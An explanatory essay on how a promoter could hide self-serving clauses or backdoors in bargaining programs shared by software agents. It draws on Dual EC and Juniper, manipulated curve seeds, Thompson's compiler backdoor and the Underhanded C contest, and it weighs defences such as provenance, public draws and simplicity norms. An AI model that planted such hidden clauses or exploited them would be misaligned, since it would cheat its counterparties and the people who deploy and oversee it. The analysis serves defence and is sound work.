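Juniper Networks makes devices that encrypt traffic between offices. In 2008 it added Dual EC to its operating system, using its own Q instead of the NSA's. It also meant to feed the output into a second generator, so that outsiders would never see the raw numbers that the attack requires. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that the second generator never ran. One routine set a shared counter to 32, and the loop that should have called the second generator would run only while the counter was 31 or less.

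The same release lengthened a random value that each connection sends unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes for the calculation to be practical. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes, and nobody outside the company knows how they chose Q or whether anyone had the corresponding d.

In 2012, an intruder altered Juniper's source code, changing only Q and, to match it, the expected result of a self-test. Juniper distributed the altered code to customers in official releases until December 2015. Anyone who knew the d for the new Q, presumably the intruder, could decrypt customers' traffic. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this by installing their own Q on a Juniper device and decrypting connections they had recorded.

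The intruder took control of the whole mechanism by replacing one constant, without needing to steal an existing key. The same could happen to Tarn's signature clause. Anyone able to edit Osei's copy could replace K with their own public key, and Osei would then be exploitable by them instead of by Tarn. A promoter who intends to use a hidden clause sparingly cannot guarantee that whoever takes it over will do the same.

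Inspection did not help much. The altered output looked as random as before, so no test of the numbers could have revealed the change. A laboratory had certified the software without noticing that the second generator never ran. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in that routine but failed to spot the shared counter. Juniper's first repair only restored its earlier Q, and the company agreed to remove Dual EC after the press covered the researchers' findings.

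### What is proved and what is inferred

The mathematics is certain, and experiments show that the attack works on real software. In 2014, Bernstein and other researchers put their own points into four widely used libraries and attacked the encrypted web connections those libraries made. With 16 processors, the attack took at most about three seconds for one version of BSAFE and about an hour for another.

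Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knew d or used it. Anyone could check a published value of d with a single multiplication. The case for intent rests on Johnson's email, the certification rule, the reported payment and the leaked memos. *The New York Times* wrote that the memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that absolute proof is hardly ever available in such cases, because an innocent explanation is always possible. Here it would have to account for several separate decisions that all helped anyone who knew d. Deliberate design is much more likely, although outsiders cannot verify it.

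Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in a 2014 talk that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly, and had no objection to other people using different points. Bernstein and colleagues reply that he did not address the rule against certifying other points, the instruction to Johnson or the payment to RSA. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, said it was regrettable that the agency had not dropped its support for Dual EC after the 2007 talk.

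The agency could have avoided the question by deriving Q from a published string with a standard scrambling function, so that it could show it had no d. (The seeds behind NIST's curves themselves are a separate question.)

### Why a bargaining agent is a different target

Dual EC could serve as the predictable generator described in the previous section. Suppose Osei's ε-grounded FairBot takes both its public meeting number and its private random draw from Dual EC. If the meeting number is long enough and Tarn knows d, Tarn can calculate the draw and identify the unconditional rounds.

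But Osei would have a record of its losses. An eavesdropper's victim sees a connection that works perfectly, but Osei could see in its log that its agent had cooperated while Tarn's defected. With ε at 0.1 and a sound generator, a defection has a one in ten chance of catching Osei's agent in an unconditional round, so three defections would all succeed by chance only once in a thousand times. Osei could therefore detect the pattern without understanding elliptic curves, as long as it kept separate records for each partner and checked them. It would also know whom to suspect, whereas nobody has publicly identified Juniper's intruder.

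Dual EC is also weak evidence for engineered salience in the strict sense, because it never looked like the natural choice. It spread through official approval, certification and a default setting that the NSA had reportedly paid for. Few companies could arrange all three for a bargaining program.

Leaving Dual EC was easier than leaving a shared bargaining program would be. Two computers can communicate securely even if they generate their random numbers in different ways, so any RSA customer could have switched without consulting anyone. If Osei drops Halfload and its partners don't, some of its deals may fail. RSA's customers kept a suspect design for years without facing that risk, so Osei might keep one even longer, despite evidence of its losses in the log.

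## Choosing one design among many that look equally natural

The doubts about Dual EC began with an unexplained constant. Tarn could give a true reason for every choice in Halfload and still favor itself. If thousands of designs have equally good reasons behind them, Tarn can search through them in private and publish the one that suits it best.

*How to manipulate curve standards*, a 2015 paper by Daniel Bernstein (who also co-wrote the history of Dual EC), Chou and colleagues, measures how much room a proposer has for such a search. It is written as mock advice to a saboteur. The paper studies elliptic curves, but the same counting applies to any standard chosen from many candidates.

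### A search behind a public test

An *acceptability criterion* is the test that a proposed standard must pass before the public will use it. An elliptic curve must at minimum resist every published attack. A more suspicious public may also ask where the curve's numbers came from.

Bernstein and colleagues assume that the proposer secretly knows of a weakness affecting a share ε of the curves that the public believes to be secure. (This ε has nothing to do with the one in the ε-grounded FairBot.) Suppose that N designs meet the criterion and that weak ones are scattered among them at random. Each design is then sound with probability 1 − ε, and all N are sound with probability (1 − ε)^N. The proposer therefore finds at least one weak design with probability

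1 − (1 − ε)^N.

This formula does not appear in the paper but follows from its model by simple arithmetic. If N is 1, the proposer succeeds with probability ε. If N is 1/ε, the probability is about 63%, and if N is 5/ε, it is over 99%. The public sees only one design and one set of reasons, so it cannot directly observe N.

Outsiders can't know ε either. As a guide, the researchers calculated how often various published attacks work against curves not selected to resist them. The rates ranged from about one curve in 16 to one in 33 million.

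The researchers had no secret weakness to plant, so they used a harmless stand-in, usually the characters BADA55 somewhere in a curve's constants. A proposer who can find a curve with such a pattern should also be able to find one with an equally rare weakness, if the weakness is as easy to check for.

### How much freedom each criterion leaves

Some standards bodies have published curves without explanation, including a Chinese agency in 2010 and a French one in 2011. If the public accepts unexplained curves, a proposer can search through weak ones and keep the first that passes the known security tests. With the stand-in, this search took 78 minutes on one processor core.

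Other standards require a constant to be the output of a *hash function*, which scrambles any input into a number of fixed length. To get an output with a particular property, a proposer has to keep trying inputs. The standard prints the input, called the *seed*, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Standards have described curves defined by such constants as "verifiably random", but readers can verify only that the constant came from the seed. The cryptographer Michael Scott objected in 1999 that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could try a million seeds.

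Bernstein and colleagues ran that search for a pattern that occurs once in 2³² curves, or about 4 billion. Only about one curve in 2¹⁵ also passed their strict security tests, so they could expect to try about 2⁴⁷ seeds. With 41 graphics cards, each hashing 170 million seeds a second, they found a suitable curve within 7 hours.

Scott suggested using the digits of π instead, and counting upwards from there to the first secure curve. Cryptographers call such constants *nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers*, after the conjuror's gesture. Brainpool, a German consortium, built its curves from the digits of *e* for the same reason. But a designer who starts from a famous number still has to decide how to turn it into a curve, and the decisions multiply:

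| Decision | Factor gained |
|---|---|
| Which of 17 natural constants to use, or its reciprocal | almost 34 |
| Where in its binary digits to start | a little over 2 |
| Whether to round or cut off the last digit | 1.5 |
| Which hash function to use | 10 |
| How to add a counter for repeated attempts | 9 |
| How long the input should be | 6 |
| Which order to store its bytes in | 2 |
| How to derive one of the curve's two constants from the other's seed | 8 |

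The researchers ran about a million (2²⁰) of these procedures. Each result had about a one in 2¹⁷ chance of containing their pattern, so they could expect around eight successes. One successful procedure started from the cosine of 1, which they could justify by pointing out that an older standard had used the sine. They report that people who see a single procedure find it very hard to imagine how many others there could have been.

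A stricter public could reject coefficients derived from hash functions or famous numbers and demand the smallest coefficient that gives a secure curve. Researchers at Microsoft proposed curves of this kind in 2014. Bernstein and colleagues found that the smallest coefficient still depended on nine other decisions, including how large the underlying prime should be, which form the curve's equation should take, and whether to fix the prime or the coefficient first. They counted 294,912 justifiable combinations of these decisions.

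Demanding the fastest secure curve narrows the choice much further, because outsiders can measure speed themselves. The researchers estimated that fewer than 80 primes could compete and that a proposer could argue for 12 sets of security requirements, which leaves fewer than 960 curves. This estimate is generous to the proposer, unlike the earlier, cautious ones.

For a weakness found in one curve in 100,000, the formula gives these results:

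| Acceptability criterion | Designs to search | Chance of finding a weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hashed from any seed | as many as the proposer can compute | close to 100% |
| Constant hashed from a famous number | about 1 million | over 99.9% |
| Smallest secure coefficient | 294,912 | 95% |
| Fastest secure curve | under 960 | under 1% |

The criterion for choosing a design can itself favour somebody. For example, the best-known curve chosen for speed is Curve25519, which Bernstein designed. Speed may still be the right criterion, but Osei should ask who proposed it as well as who proposed the design.

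Bernstein and colleagues knew of no rule that would leave only one curve. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda doubts that strict rules can do as much as their supporters hope. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* (2023), he argued that no choice is objectively best and that people can argue rationally for many of them.

### Counting cooperation programs

No published count of this kind turned up for cooperation programs. An invented one shows how quickly the numbers could grow. Suppose Tarn is writing a version of Halfload that first establishes trust by proof and then divides the savings, and that it can defend every option below:

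| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| What to prove about the other program | that it cooperates for certain, or with at least a stated probability | 2 |
| Whether to add PrudentBot's second test | yes or no | 2 |
| Which axioms to use | four standard systems of different strength | 4 |
| How long a proof to search for | a thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand or a million characters | 4 |
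| What to do if the search fails | defect, or simulate the other program and copy it | 2 |
| Which bargaining rule to use | largest total, largest product or largest smaller gain | 3 |
| How to set the no-deal payoffs | zero for both, market prices or each side's own evidence | 3 |
| How to scale the gains | in euros, in points or relative to each side's best plan | 3 |
| How to break ties | earlier slot or coin toss | 2 |

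The numbers multiply to 6,912 designs. If one design in 1,000 has a flaw that only Tarn has noticed, such as axioms that fail against a rare kind of opponent, the formula gives Tarn a 99.9% chance of finding at least one flawed design, and it can expect to find about seven. If a stricter criterion left only 20 designs, the chance would fall to 2%. The public would have to settle a great deal to narrow the choice that far, since fixing everything except the bargaining rule, the scaling and the tie-break would still leave Tarn 18 designs.

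### When weak designs are not scattered at random

These percentages assume that each design is weak or sound independently of the others. Bernstein and colleagues make a similar assumption when they estimate how much computation a search through seeds would take. The assumption is reasonable for seeds because a hash function produces unrelated curves even from similar seeds. They also warn that the usual security tests might happen to exclude every curve with the secret weakness, or might make such curves more common among those that remain.

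The assumption is much less plausible for cooperation programs, because two designs that share a bargaining rule behave alike. Suppose a flaw depends only on the last four decisions in the table, which allow 54 combinations, each appearing in 128 of the 6,912 designs. If each combination has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the expected number of flawed designs is still about seven, but Tarn has only about a 5% chance of finding any. If Tarn does find a flawed combination, it can choose from 128 versions and publish the one that looks most natural.

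Designs with an open tilt may also be far more common than one in 1,000. The earlier negotiation over plans X, Y and Z can be tested with the three bargaining rules, three ways of setting the no-deal payoffs (zero for both companies, 3 for Tarn alone, or 1.5 for Osei alone) and three ways of measuring gains (in euros, in euros with Tarn's gains counted at half, or relative to each side's best plan). Of the 27 combinations, 8 lead to X, which is Tarn's favourite, 9 lead to Y and 10 lead to Z. No ties arise, so 2,048 of the 6,912 designs would give Tarn its favourite plan in this negotiation.

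With tilts that common, restricting the choice to fewer designs hardly helps. A random selection of 20 designs would almost certainly include one that leads to X, and a selection of five would 83% of the time. These figures are for a single negotiation. A design that favours Tarn over thousands of deals should be rarer, since a rule that helps Tarn with one partner may hurt it with another. Still, a strict criterion protects Osei mainly against rare flaws, and Osei would have to find common tilts by examining the design itself.

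### Where NIST's seeds came from

*Provenance* is the record of how somebody chose a design and its constants. The curves Scott complained about are among the most widely used in cryptography, and they had almost no provenance until October 2026. NIST published them in 2000 with seeds that the NSA had supplied without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

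Cook (2026) writes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that suspicion about the curves' seeds held back their adoption. Jerry Solinas, who generated the seeds at the NSA, remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Jerry deserves a raise", but not the exact words. He died in early 2023, and that October Valsorda offered $12,288 for the phrases he had hashed.

People who searched for the phrases failed because there weren't any. In *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, Owen (2026) recounts how an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude guessed instead that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator in 1990s software. In some seeds, every 32-bit block began with a zero, which would happen by chance about once in 5,810 cases but always happens with one common generator. Claude ran that generator backwards from the seeds and got clock readings from 1997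 and 1998.

The original program started the generator from the current time in seconds, drew 20 bytes as a seed and tested whether they gave a valid curve. If they didn't, it drew the next 20. The seed for P-256, one of the most common curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August 1997. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the program to confirm the result. He awarded the bounty to Anthropic's team, which gave it to charity.

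Some details remain unexplained. The 876th candidate in the P-256 run would also have worked, but the published curve does not use it. The P-224 run had three valid candidates that were not used. Across all ten seeds of this type, including five from an earlier standard, 11 valid candidates went unpublished. Valsorda considered several explanations, such as a bug in the original program, but none fitted well. Owen adds that one seed for another family of curves is still unexplained, as are most of the curves' standard starting points.

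In the search model, how much these gaps matter depends on how rare the weakness is. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 valid candidates, which gives about a billion possibilities for each curve. That would be plenty to find a weakness that affects one curve in a million, but the chance of finding one that affects one in a trillion would be only 0.1%.

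In 2017, Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to target a hypothetical class of very rare weak curves, but it required choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds, which the discovery rules out. The case against a more common weakness rests on an older argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who thought it implausible that public researchers would have missed such a large class of weak curves for so long. Their argument is persuasive only if public researchers are nearly as capable as the NSA.

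If the clock readings only show when somebody ran the program, the NSA had much less freedom, because it could have chosen only among the valid candidates in each run. For P-224, there were four candidates up to and including the published one, which gives a 0.4% chance that at least one had a one-in-1,000 weakness.

### Keeping a full record

Claude could reconstruct the seeds only because the generator was poor. If Solinas had rolled dice, his choice would have been just as honest, but nobody could ever have shown that it was. His own recollection was sincere but wrong. Tarn should therefore record how it chooses Halfload's constants as it chooses them, including the code, the inputs and every candidate it rejects.

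Somebody also has to check the published procedure, because an unchecked one reassures people without protecting them. Brainpool published its curves and its procedure in 2005. When Bernstein and colleagues ran the procedure ten years later, it did not produce any of the standard curves shorter than 512 bits. A later Brainpool document contained a slightly different procedure that did produce them. The researchers found no public mention of the mismatch and suggested that perhaps nobody had tried to verify the curves. They did not accuse Brainpool of manipulation, and an ordinary mistake would explain what they found.

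An honest designer may also have a reason to withhold an explanation. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in the 1970s, contained unexplained constants from the NSA. Many people suspected a back door, but the constants turned out to strengthen the cipher against an attack that was still secret at the time. The weaker part was the length of the key, which was public. Bernstein (2016) portrays this length as the result of haggling in which IBM opened at 128 bits, the NSA opened at 32, and they settled on 56. Tarn could likewise claim that explaining a constant would reveal a trade secret, and Osei could not tell whether this was true.

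Even a complete record of one procedure leaves out the procedures that Tarn tried earlier and abandoned. The million procedures that Bernstein and colleagues ran were all reproducible. To limit the search, Tarn would have to commit to a procedure before it could know the result.

### Drawing constants in public

A public random draw can provide that commitment. Suppose Halfload breaks ties with a coin toss computed by hashing a published seed together with the load number. If Tarn can choose the seed and can foresee the load numbers of next year's 1,000 ties, it can try a million seeds and keep the best. A randomly drawn seed would give Tarn's agents about 500 wins, while the best of a million would give them about 575, even though every toss would still follow the published rule.

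Tarn could instead publish the finished code and announce that the seed will be derived from the winning numbers of a particular national lottery draw the following month. This would stop it from searching for a favourable seed, unless it could influence the lottery. The announcement would have to specify exactly how to turn the numbers into a seed and what to do if the draw is cancelled. If Tarn could quietly abandon an attempt and start again, it would recover some of its advantage. Choosing the best of ten draws would give its agents about 524 wins.

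The order of events is essential because a proposer can look through thousands of public texts before choosing one. Bernstein and colleagues mention newspapers and historical documents as possible sources of constants, and one older cipher took part of its design from the US Declaration of Independence. Anyone can look up these texts, but if the public accepts one chosen after such a search, the proposer has as much freedom as with arbitrary seeds.

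The same method could select a whole design. If a lottery picked one of the 6,912 versions of Halfload, Tarn's chance of getting a version with the one-in-1,000 flaw would fall from 99.9% to 0.1%, and its chance of getting a version that leads to plan X would fall from 100% to about 30%. A public winner would also stand out from the other versions, so designers might converge on it without Tarn promoting anything.

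But somebody has to write the list of versions, and Tarn could fill it with versions that favour Tarn. Designers might also object to choosing a bargaining rule by lot, because some rules are better than others for the people they serve, whereas the choice of random seed makes little difference.

### Open design competitions

In an open competition, designers submit entries and criticise one another's work before a jury chooses. If Tarn submits one of 20 equally attractive entries, it has about a 1 in 20 chance of winning, so even a flaw that no one discovers has only about that chance of reaching the public. The chance would be higher if Tarn's entry were already well known, or if Tarn submitted several entries through partners.

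Competitors also have a reason to look for each other's flaws. NIST chose SHA-3, a standard hash function, through such a competition, and some 200 cryptographers took part over several years. A freight standard would attract far fewer experts, and a promoter could overload them with long entries that have many optional parts.

Rivalry among entrants should work better against hidden flaws that help one of them than against biases that help many. Every other entrant has a reason to expose a flaw that helps only Tarn. But if Halfload gives €60 to whoever supplies the lorry, other lorry owners gain as well and have no reason to complain. A jury of large hauliers might make "rewards investment in vehicles" one of the criteria. Osei and other companies without lorries would need seats on the jury, or at least a say in how it scored the entries.

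A competition also settles only the question its organisers ask. Bernstein and colleagues made their manipulated curves with Keccak, the winner of the SHA-3 competition, which they could defend as the most modern choice. Keccak also sped up their search through seeds, and the ten hash functions in their count of procedures were all standard variants of it. If a jury chose Halfload's bargaining rule but left the no-deal payoffs and the scaling to whoever wrote the development kit, Tarn could still choose among nine combinations of the two.

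## What a preference for simple designs catches and misses

Osei and the other adopters cannot see how many designs Tarn tried before publishing Halfload, but they could agree to always use the shortest design that does the job. This *simplicity norm* may do little to limit Tarn's private search, since the rule of choosing the smallest secure coefficient still left hundreds of thousands of possible curves. It should work better against hidden clauses, because a clause makes the program longer, and adopters can measure that added length even if they can't tell what the clause is for.

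### What a clause adds to a program's length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 things, so if the freight industry keeps a register of 1,000 developers, Tarn needs about ten bits to single itself out:

```
if the opponent's developer number is 417:
    cooperate
else:
    run FairBot
```

The condition around the number is longer than the number itself, and a reader can understand all of it. A reader who wonders why developer 417 gets special treatment can look up that developer in the register. But rivals can copy the number, just as they can copy the label "TARN-7".

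To reserve the benefit for itself, Tarn needs a secret that nobody can guess. Cryptographers usually want at least 128 bits, which leaves a rival with 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try. Tarn can't save space by picking a secret with a short description, such as some digits of π. If a 40-bit program could print the secret, a rival could find it by running all trillion programs of that length. Strings with short descriptions are also rare. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) credits Kolmogorov with a counting argument, which implies that fewer than one 128-bit string in 250 million has a description shorter than 100 bits. An unguessable secret therefore has to be long and look arbitrary. Tarn's signature clause puts only a public key in Osei's copy, but even that takes about 256 bits in common schemes.

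A simplicity norm is most useful against clauses that readers cannot interpret, such as one that uses such a key. Vik doesn't need to understand the key to delete the lines that use it, check that the program still does everything in its specification, and publish the result as a shorter rival. Deleting the clause changes nothing that anyone without Tarn's private key can observe, so the clause is hard to find by testing but easy to remove.

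Deleting code that does nothing in ordinary tests is risky, because it may be there to handle a rare emergency. Vik might remove a sound safety check along with the clause, unless the specification lists the emergencies the program must handle.

Adopters would have to enforce the norm through this kind of competition, since no procedure can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the standard proof. Suppose some program could calculate it. A second program could then go through all texts in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a text that no program that short can print. Tarn therefore has no general way to prove that nothing shorter than Halfload exists, although Vik can prove that Halfload is too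 long by producing something shorter.

Short programs are also easier to review. *MalTotal* (2026) reports that language models looking for malicious code missed the fewest malicious samples when shown only the relevant snippets (2% in JavaScript and none in Python). Irrelevant code made them less accurate. The result supports short bargaining programs only indirectly, because the samples were ordinary malware and the relevant snippets had to be picked out first.

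### Rewards for readable programs

Critch and colleagues give another reason to expect plain designs to do well. FairBot may defect against a cooperator whose code is convoluted, because its search can run out before it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. FairBot does cooperate with a broad class of programs that reward easily verified cooperation, so a population containing FairBots favours programs that reward readable designs. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem whether this would eventually lead a whole population to reward readability.

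This pressure would hardly affect Tarn's clause. Vik's FairBot searches only for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with Vik, and the clause in Osei's copy only adds a case in which the copy cooperates. Vik's proof needs a few more lines to cover the extra condition, but it doesn't have to settle whether the condition holds, because the copy cooperates with Vik either way. The clause does harm only when Osei meets Tarn, and no other agent gains by looking for it. Proof-searching agents would thus punish messy concealment but not a tidy clause that makes its victim too cooperative.

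### Constants with a legitimate use

Tarn can avoid explaining an arbitrary constant by giving it a legitimate use. A program that installs its own updates should check that they come from the publisher, which requires the publisher's public key. Any adequate version of Halfload then contains some 256 arbitrary bits that Vik cannot delete, and Tarn can use the same key in the hidden clause. Bédard shows that describing a string twice takes only a fixed amount more than describing it once, however long the string is. Tarn therefore only has to add a condition for the hidden clause, not a key as well.

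Vik could still find the condition by deleting it and seeing that updates keep working. Tarn's best response would be to use one routine for both purposes, such as "accept signed instructions from the publisher", and to describe a concession in a negotiation as one of those instructions.

Programs also often contain a *version hash*, the hash of the specification they follow, which lets two agents confirm that they use the same edition. Osei can recompute this hash if Tarn has published the specification. If Tarn hasn't, Osei can't distinguish the hash from a public key put in its place. Adopters could require every constant in the program to be recomputable. A public key fails that test because it comes from a secret, so the updates would need a separate program, preferably with a key that somebody other than Tarn controls. The whole system would be slightly longer, but the part that decides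 who gets what would contain no unexplained constants.

All this assumes that adopters decide what "adequate" means. If Tarn writes the specification, Tarn can require a feature that needs a key, which would disqualify every shorter design without that feature.

### Clauses outside the program

FairBot is five lines long because it calls a proof search. Critch and colleagues write out that search in a few lines of Python, but they don't write out the proof checker it uses, which they assume is sound. A working checker is much longer than FairBot, so counting only FairBot's own lines ignores most of the design, including the axioms and libraries where Tarn could put a clause.

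Tarn could even use the *compiler*, the program that turns readable source code into the binary file that a computer runs. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described the method in a prize lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). It has three steps:

1. Alter the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the system's login program, it adds a password known only to the attacker.
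2. Alter it again so that, whenever it compiles its own source code, it puts both alterations back.
3. Compile this altered source once, install the resulting binary, and restore the original source.

Afterwards the source code of both the compiler and the login program is clean, but the attacker's password works. Recompiling everything doesn't help, because the tampered compiler does the recompiling. A tampered compiler could recognise FairBot's source in the same way and add Tarn's exception to every compiled copy, while the source that adopters read would still be five lines long. Thompson pointed out that he could have used an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead, and that the flaw gets harder to find at each lower level.

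Thompson had built the backdoored compiler. In *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, the programmer Russ Cox (2023) describes getting the code from him and running it. The backdoor consisted of 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, and it increased the compiler from 10,724 bytes to 12,918. Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the compiler in the 1970s. They noticed something wrong because a bug made it grow each time it compiled itself, and they eventually broke the mechanism, though Thompson recalls that they never found out what it was. A rule favoring short source code would not cover this growth, which was in the binary.

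*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a defence. The user takes the suspect compiler's source and compiles it with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the suspect compiler is supposed to, although its bytes will differ. The user then compiles the same source with that result and compares the output, bit for bit, with the suspect binary. If the source accurately describes the suspect compiler, the two files match. The suspect compiler never runs during either compilation, so it cannot interfere.

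The unrelated compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as it doesn't contain a matching attack. An old compiler is a good choice, since its makers could hardly have planned for a program that didn't exist yet. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small compiler called tcc, with the widely used gcc as the unrelated compiler. Both compilers have to interpret the source in the same way, and the suspect compiler has to produce identical output each time it runs on the same input. Few adopters would want to run this check themselves, but one trusted organisation could run it for everyone and publish fingerprints of the files that passed.

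Wheeler says that a match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. If Tarn publishes axioms that contain a long contradiction, a perfect compiler will include them. An attacker could also put malicious code into the source of one compiler release, let it install itself in the binary, and remove it from the next release's source. Somebody would have to check every release, since reading only the latest source would miss it.

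### Who picks the language

The shortest program in one language may not be the shortest in another. By the *invariance theorem*, the length of the shortest program for any text differs between two general-purpose programming languages by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the text. This is because a program in one language will run in the other if you put an interpreter of fixed length in front of it. Kolmogorov, whom Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits. That difference hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*. But Tarn's secret might take only 128 bits, and FairBot takes about 800 as ordinary text, so the choice of language could easily determine whether the clean version or the tampered one is shorter.

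A promoter could exploit this. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that any given string is as simple as possible on some machine. Tarn could publish a convenient language for freight in which the single word "settle" runs Halfload with its clause, while the clean version takes a page. A related problem affects AIXI, an idealised agent that gives more weight to simpler explanations of what it observes. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a hostile choice of the machine that defines simplicity can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Adopters might demand that a new language have a short interpreter in some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the choice to the reference language. In practice, adopters could choose an old language with many other uses before anybody submits a design.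 Tarn could still favour one established language over another, but it couldn't invent one for the purpose.

### A short program for checking warheads

Some flaws need neither an added condition nor a constant. The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write C code that looked innocent but secretly misbehaved. Its 2015 task resembled Osei and Tarn's problem, because two parties that distrusted each other had to accept the same program.

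*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016), written by the contest's organizer, describes a competition to write a deliberately flawed program for inspecting nuclear warheads. Two imaginary states have agreed to dismantle warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each one is real. A gamma-ray scan would show this but would also reveal secrets of the weapon's design, so the states want a program that compares the scan with a reference pattern and reports only yes or no. Entries had to work correctly in general but answer yes to a fake under special conditions that the state presenting the warhead could arrange. Shorter and more readable entries earned more points because flaws are harder to hide in them. Entries also earned more points if their flaws rarely occurred by accident and could plausibly pass as honest mistakes.

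More than 40 people entered. The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote 66 lines in three files. They smooth the scan, pick out its peaks and compare them with the reference by a standard formula. A computer can store a fractional number in eight bytes or in four, and the program uses the name `float_t` for the type it uses. A shared file defines `float_t` as eight bytes. The flaw, which Åkesson explains in a separate document, is that the file that makes the final comparison doesn't include the shared file. It therefore uses the definition in a system file, where `float_t` is usually four bytes.

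The comparison therefore reads each number as two smaller ones. It reaches its set number of values halfway through the scan and ignores the rest. The misreading also flattens the peaks, so a count of 10 looks much like a count of 1,000. A state could remove most of the plutonium and, to pass a separate check on total radiation, add another radioactive material whose peaks fall in the ignored half. The documentation recommended a matching threshold of 0.6, and one of Åkesson's forged scans passed at thresholds up to 0.72.

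A reviewer applying a simplicity norm would have found very little to object to. Including the missing file would make the program longer and require renaming the type, because the two definitions clash. Replacing `float_t` with `double` in the faulty file would fix it and save five characters, so a contest for the shortest code might have removed the flaw by luck, without anyone learning it was there. One runner-up's flaw was a single missing letter, which turned a test for infinite values into a sine calculation.

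The contest does not show how often such code would fool a reviewer, because the judges knew that every entry contained a flaw and were choosing the cleverest of many attempts. Their comments give the norm some support. They found it suspicious that one entry copied its data into an elaborate structure when a simple loop would have worked, and they thought another's complicated error messages gave it away. The winner shows that a skilled enough author can hide a flaw without such complications. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative sponsored the contest. According to its *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, there were then no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms control.

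The drawback for Tarn is that either state could use a flaw of this kind once it knew about the missing file, because Åkesson's program contains no secret. JustBot differs from FairBot in one reference and can be just as short if the kit already includes a copy of FairBot. Any opponent that spots the difference can likewise exploit JustBot. By keeping out arbitrary constants, a simplicity norm pushes a promoter away from clauses that only it can trigger and towards flaws that anybody can use. Tarn could still benefit from a flaw that helps whoever supplies the lorry, since that is usually Tarn.

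### Cases that a short design leaves open

Designers can also make a program shorter by leaving more of its behaviour unspecified. The even-split version of Halfload has a short rule, which is to divide the saving equally, but it doesn't define the saving. Suppose Tarn's development kit by default pays the lorry's owner €20 for wear before dividing the rest, and the real wear is negligible. Of each €100 saved, €80 is left to share, so Osei gets €40 and Tarn gets €60, including the wear payment. The published rule is still an even split, but the kit's default has brought back the self-serving term.

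Proof-based designs have gaps too. Critch and colleagues don't specify how long a proof their programs should search for, and this limit can reverse what a program does. CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. It finds the proof and defects if the limit is a billion characters (about 200,000 pages). The rest of the program is the same, so whoever sets the limit in the kit decides whether adopters are safe.

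The order of the proof search is another gap. The paper's programs go through possible proofs alphabetically, but a usable version needs shortcuts. Critch and colleagues note a trade-off between letting implementations differ and verifying them quickly, and ask how much two programs could differ and still cooperate. If they could not differ much, adopters would have a strong reason to copy one kit in full, including every default that the short specification left out.

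Osei could demand that the specification cover these cases, but that would make it longer. A norm that rewards brevity alone would penalise the more complete design, even though that design leaves Tarn less to decide.

### Three versions of the norm

Adopters could apply the norm to the program alone, or count everything it depends on. They could also accept a somewhat longer program if it came with a short proof that it was impartial. These norms differ in what they would catch:

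| Where the tilt is | Shortest code | Shortest code, dependencies counted | Short code with a short proof of impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| An added label or key | Caught by a shorter rival | Caught by a shorter rival | Caught, because the proof fails |
| A constant that also has an honest use | Often missed | Often missed | Caught if the proof covers every use |
| A library, compiler or axiom | Missed | Caught if a shorter clean version exists | Caught only if the proof covers it and the checker is sound |
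| A language made for the purpose | Missed | Caught, because the interpreter counts | Caught if the proof covers what the commands do |
| An apparent slip | Usually missed | Usually missed | Caught if the proof concerns the code that runs |
| A case left to the kit's defaults | Missed, and encouraged | Caught only if the kit counts and a shorter one exists | Caught if the proof has to cover every case |

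Counting only the program's own lines is easy for anyone and a reasonable first filter against crude clauses. But Tarn can defeat it by moving a few lines into a library, so adopters shouldn't treat a short program as evidence of a fair one.

Counting all dependencies prevents that method but makes small additions hard to see. Thompson's attack enlarged his compiler by a fifth. The same 2,194 bytes would add about 0.02% to a ten-megabyte compiler, and legitimate differences between compilers are much larger than that. A better count would include only what a design adds to tools that everyone already had. Information theorists call this measure *conditional complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a text when given another text. If the given text is a compiler and a set of libraries from before Halfload existed, any change that Tarn makes to them adds to the count. To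 avoid this, Tarn would have to get tools it had already altered accepted as the given text, and it is unlikely to have tampered with all the old ones in advance.

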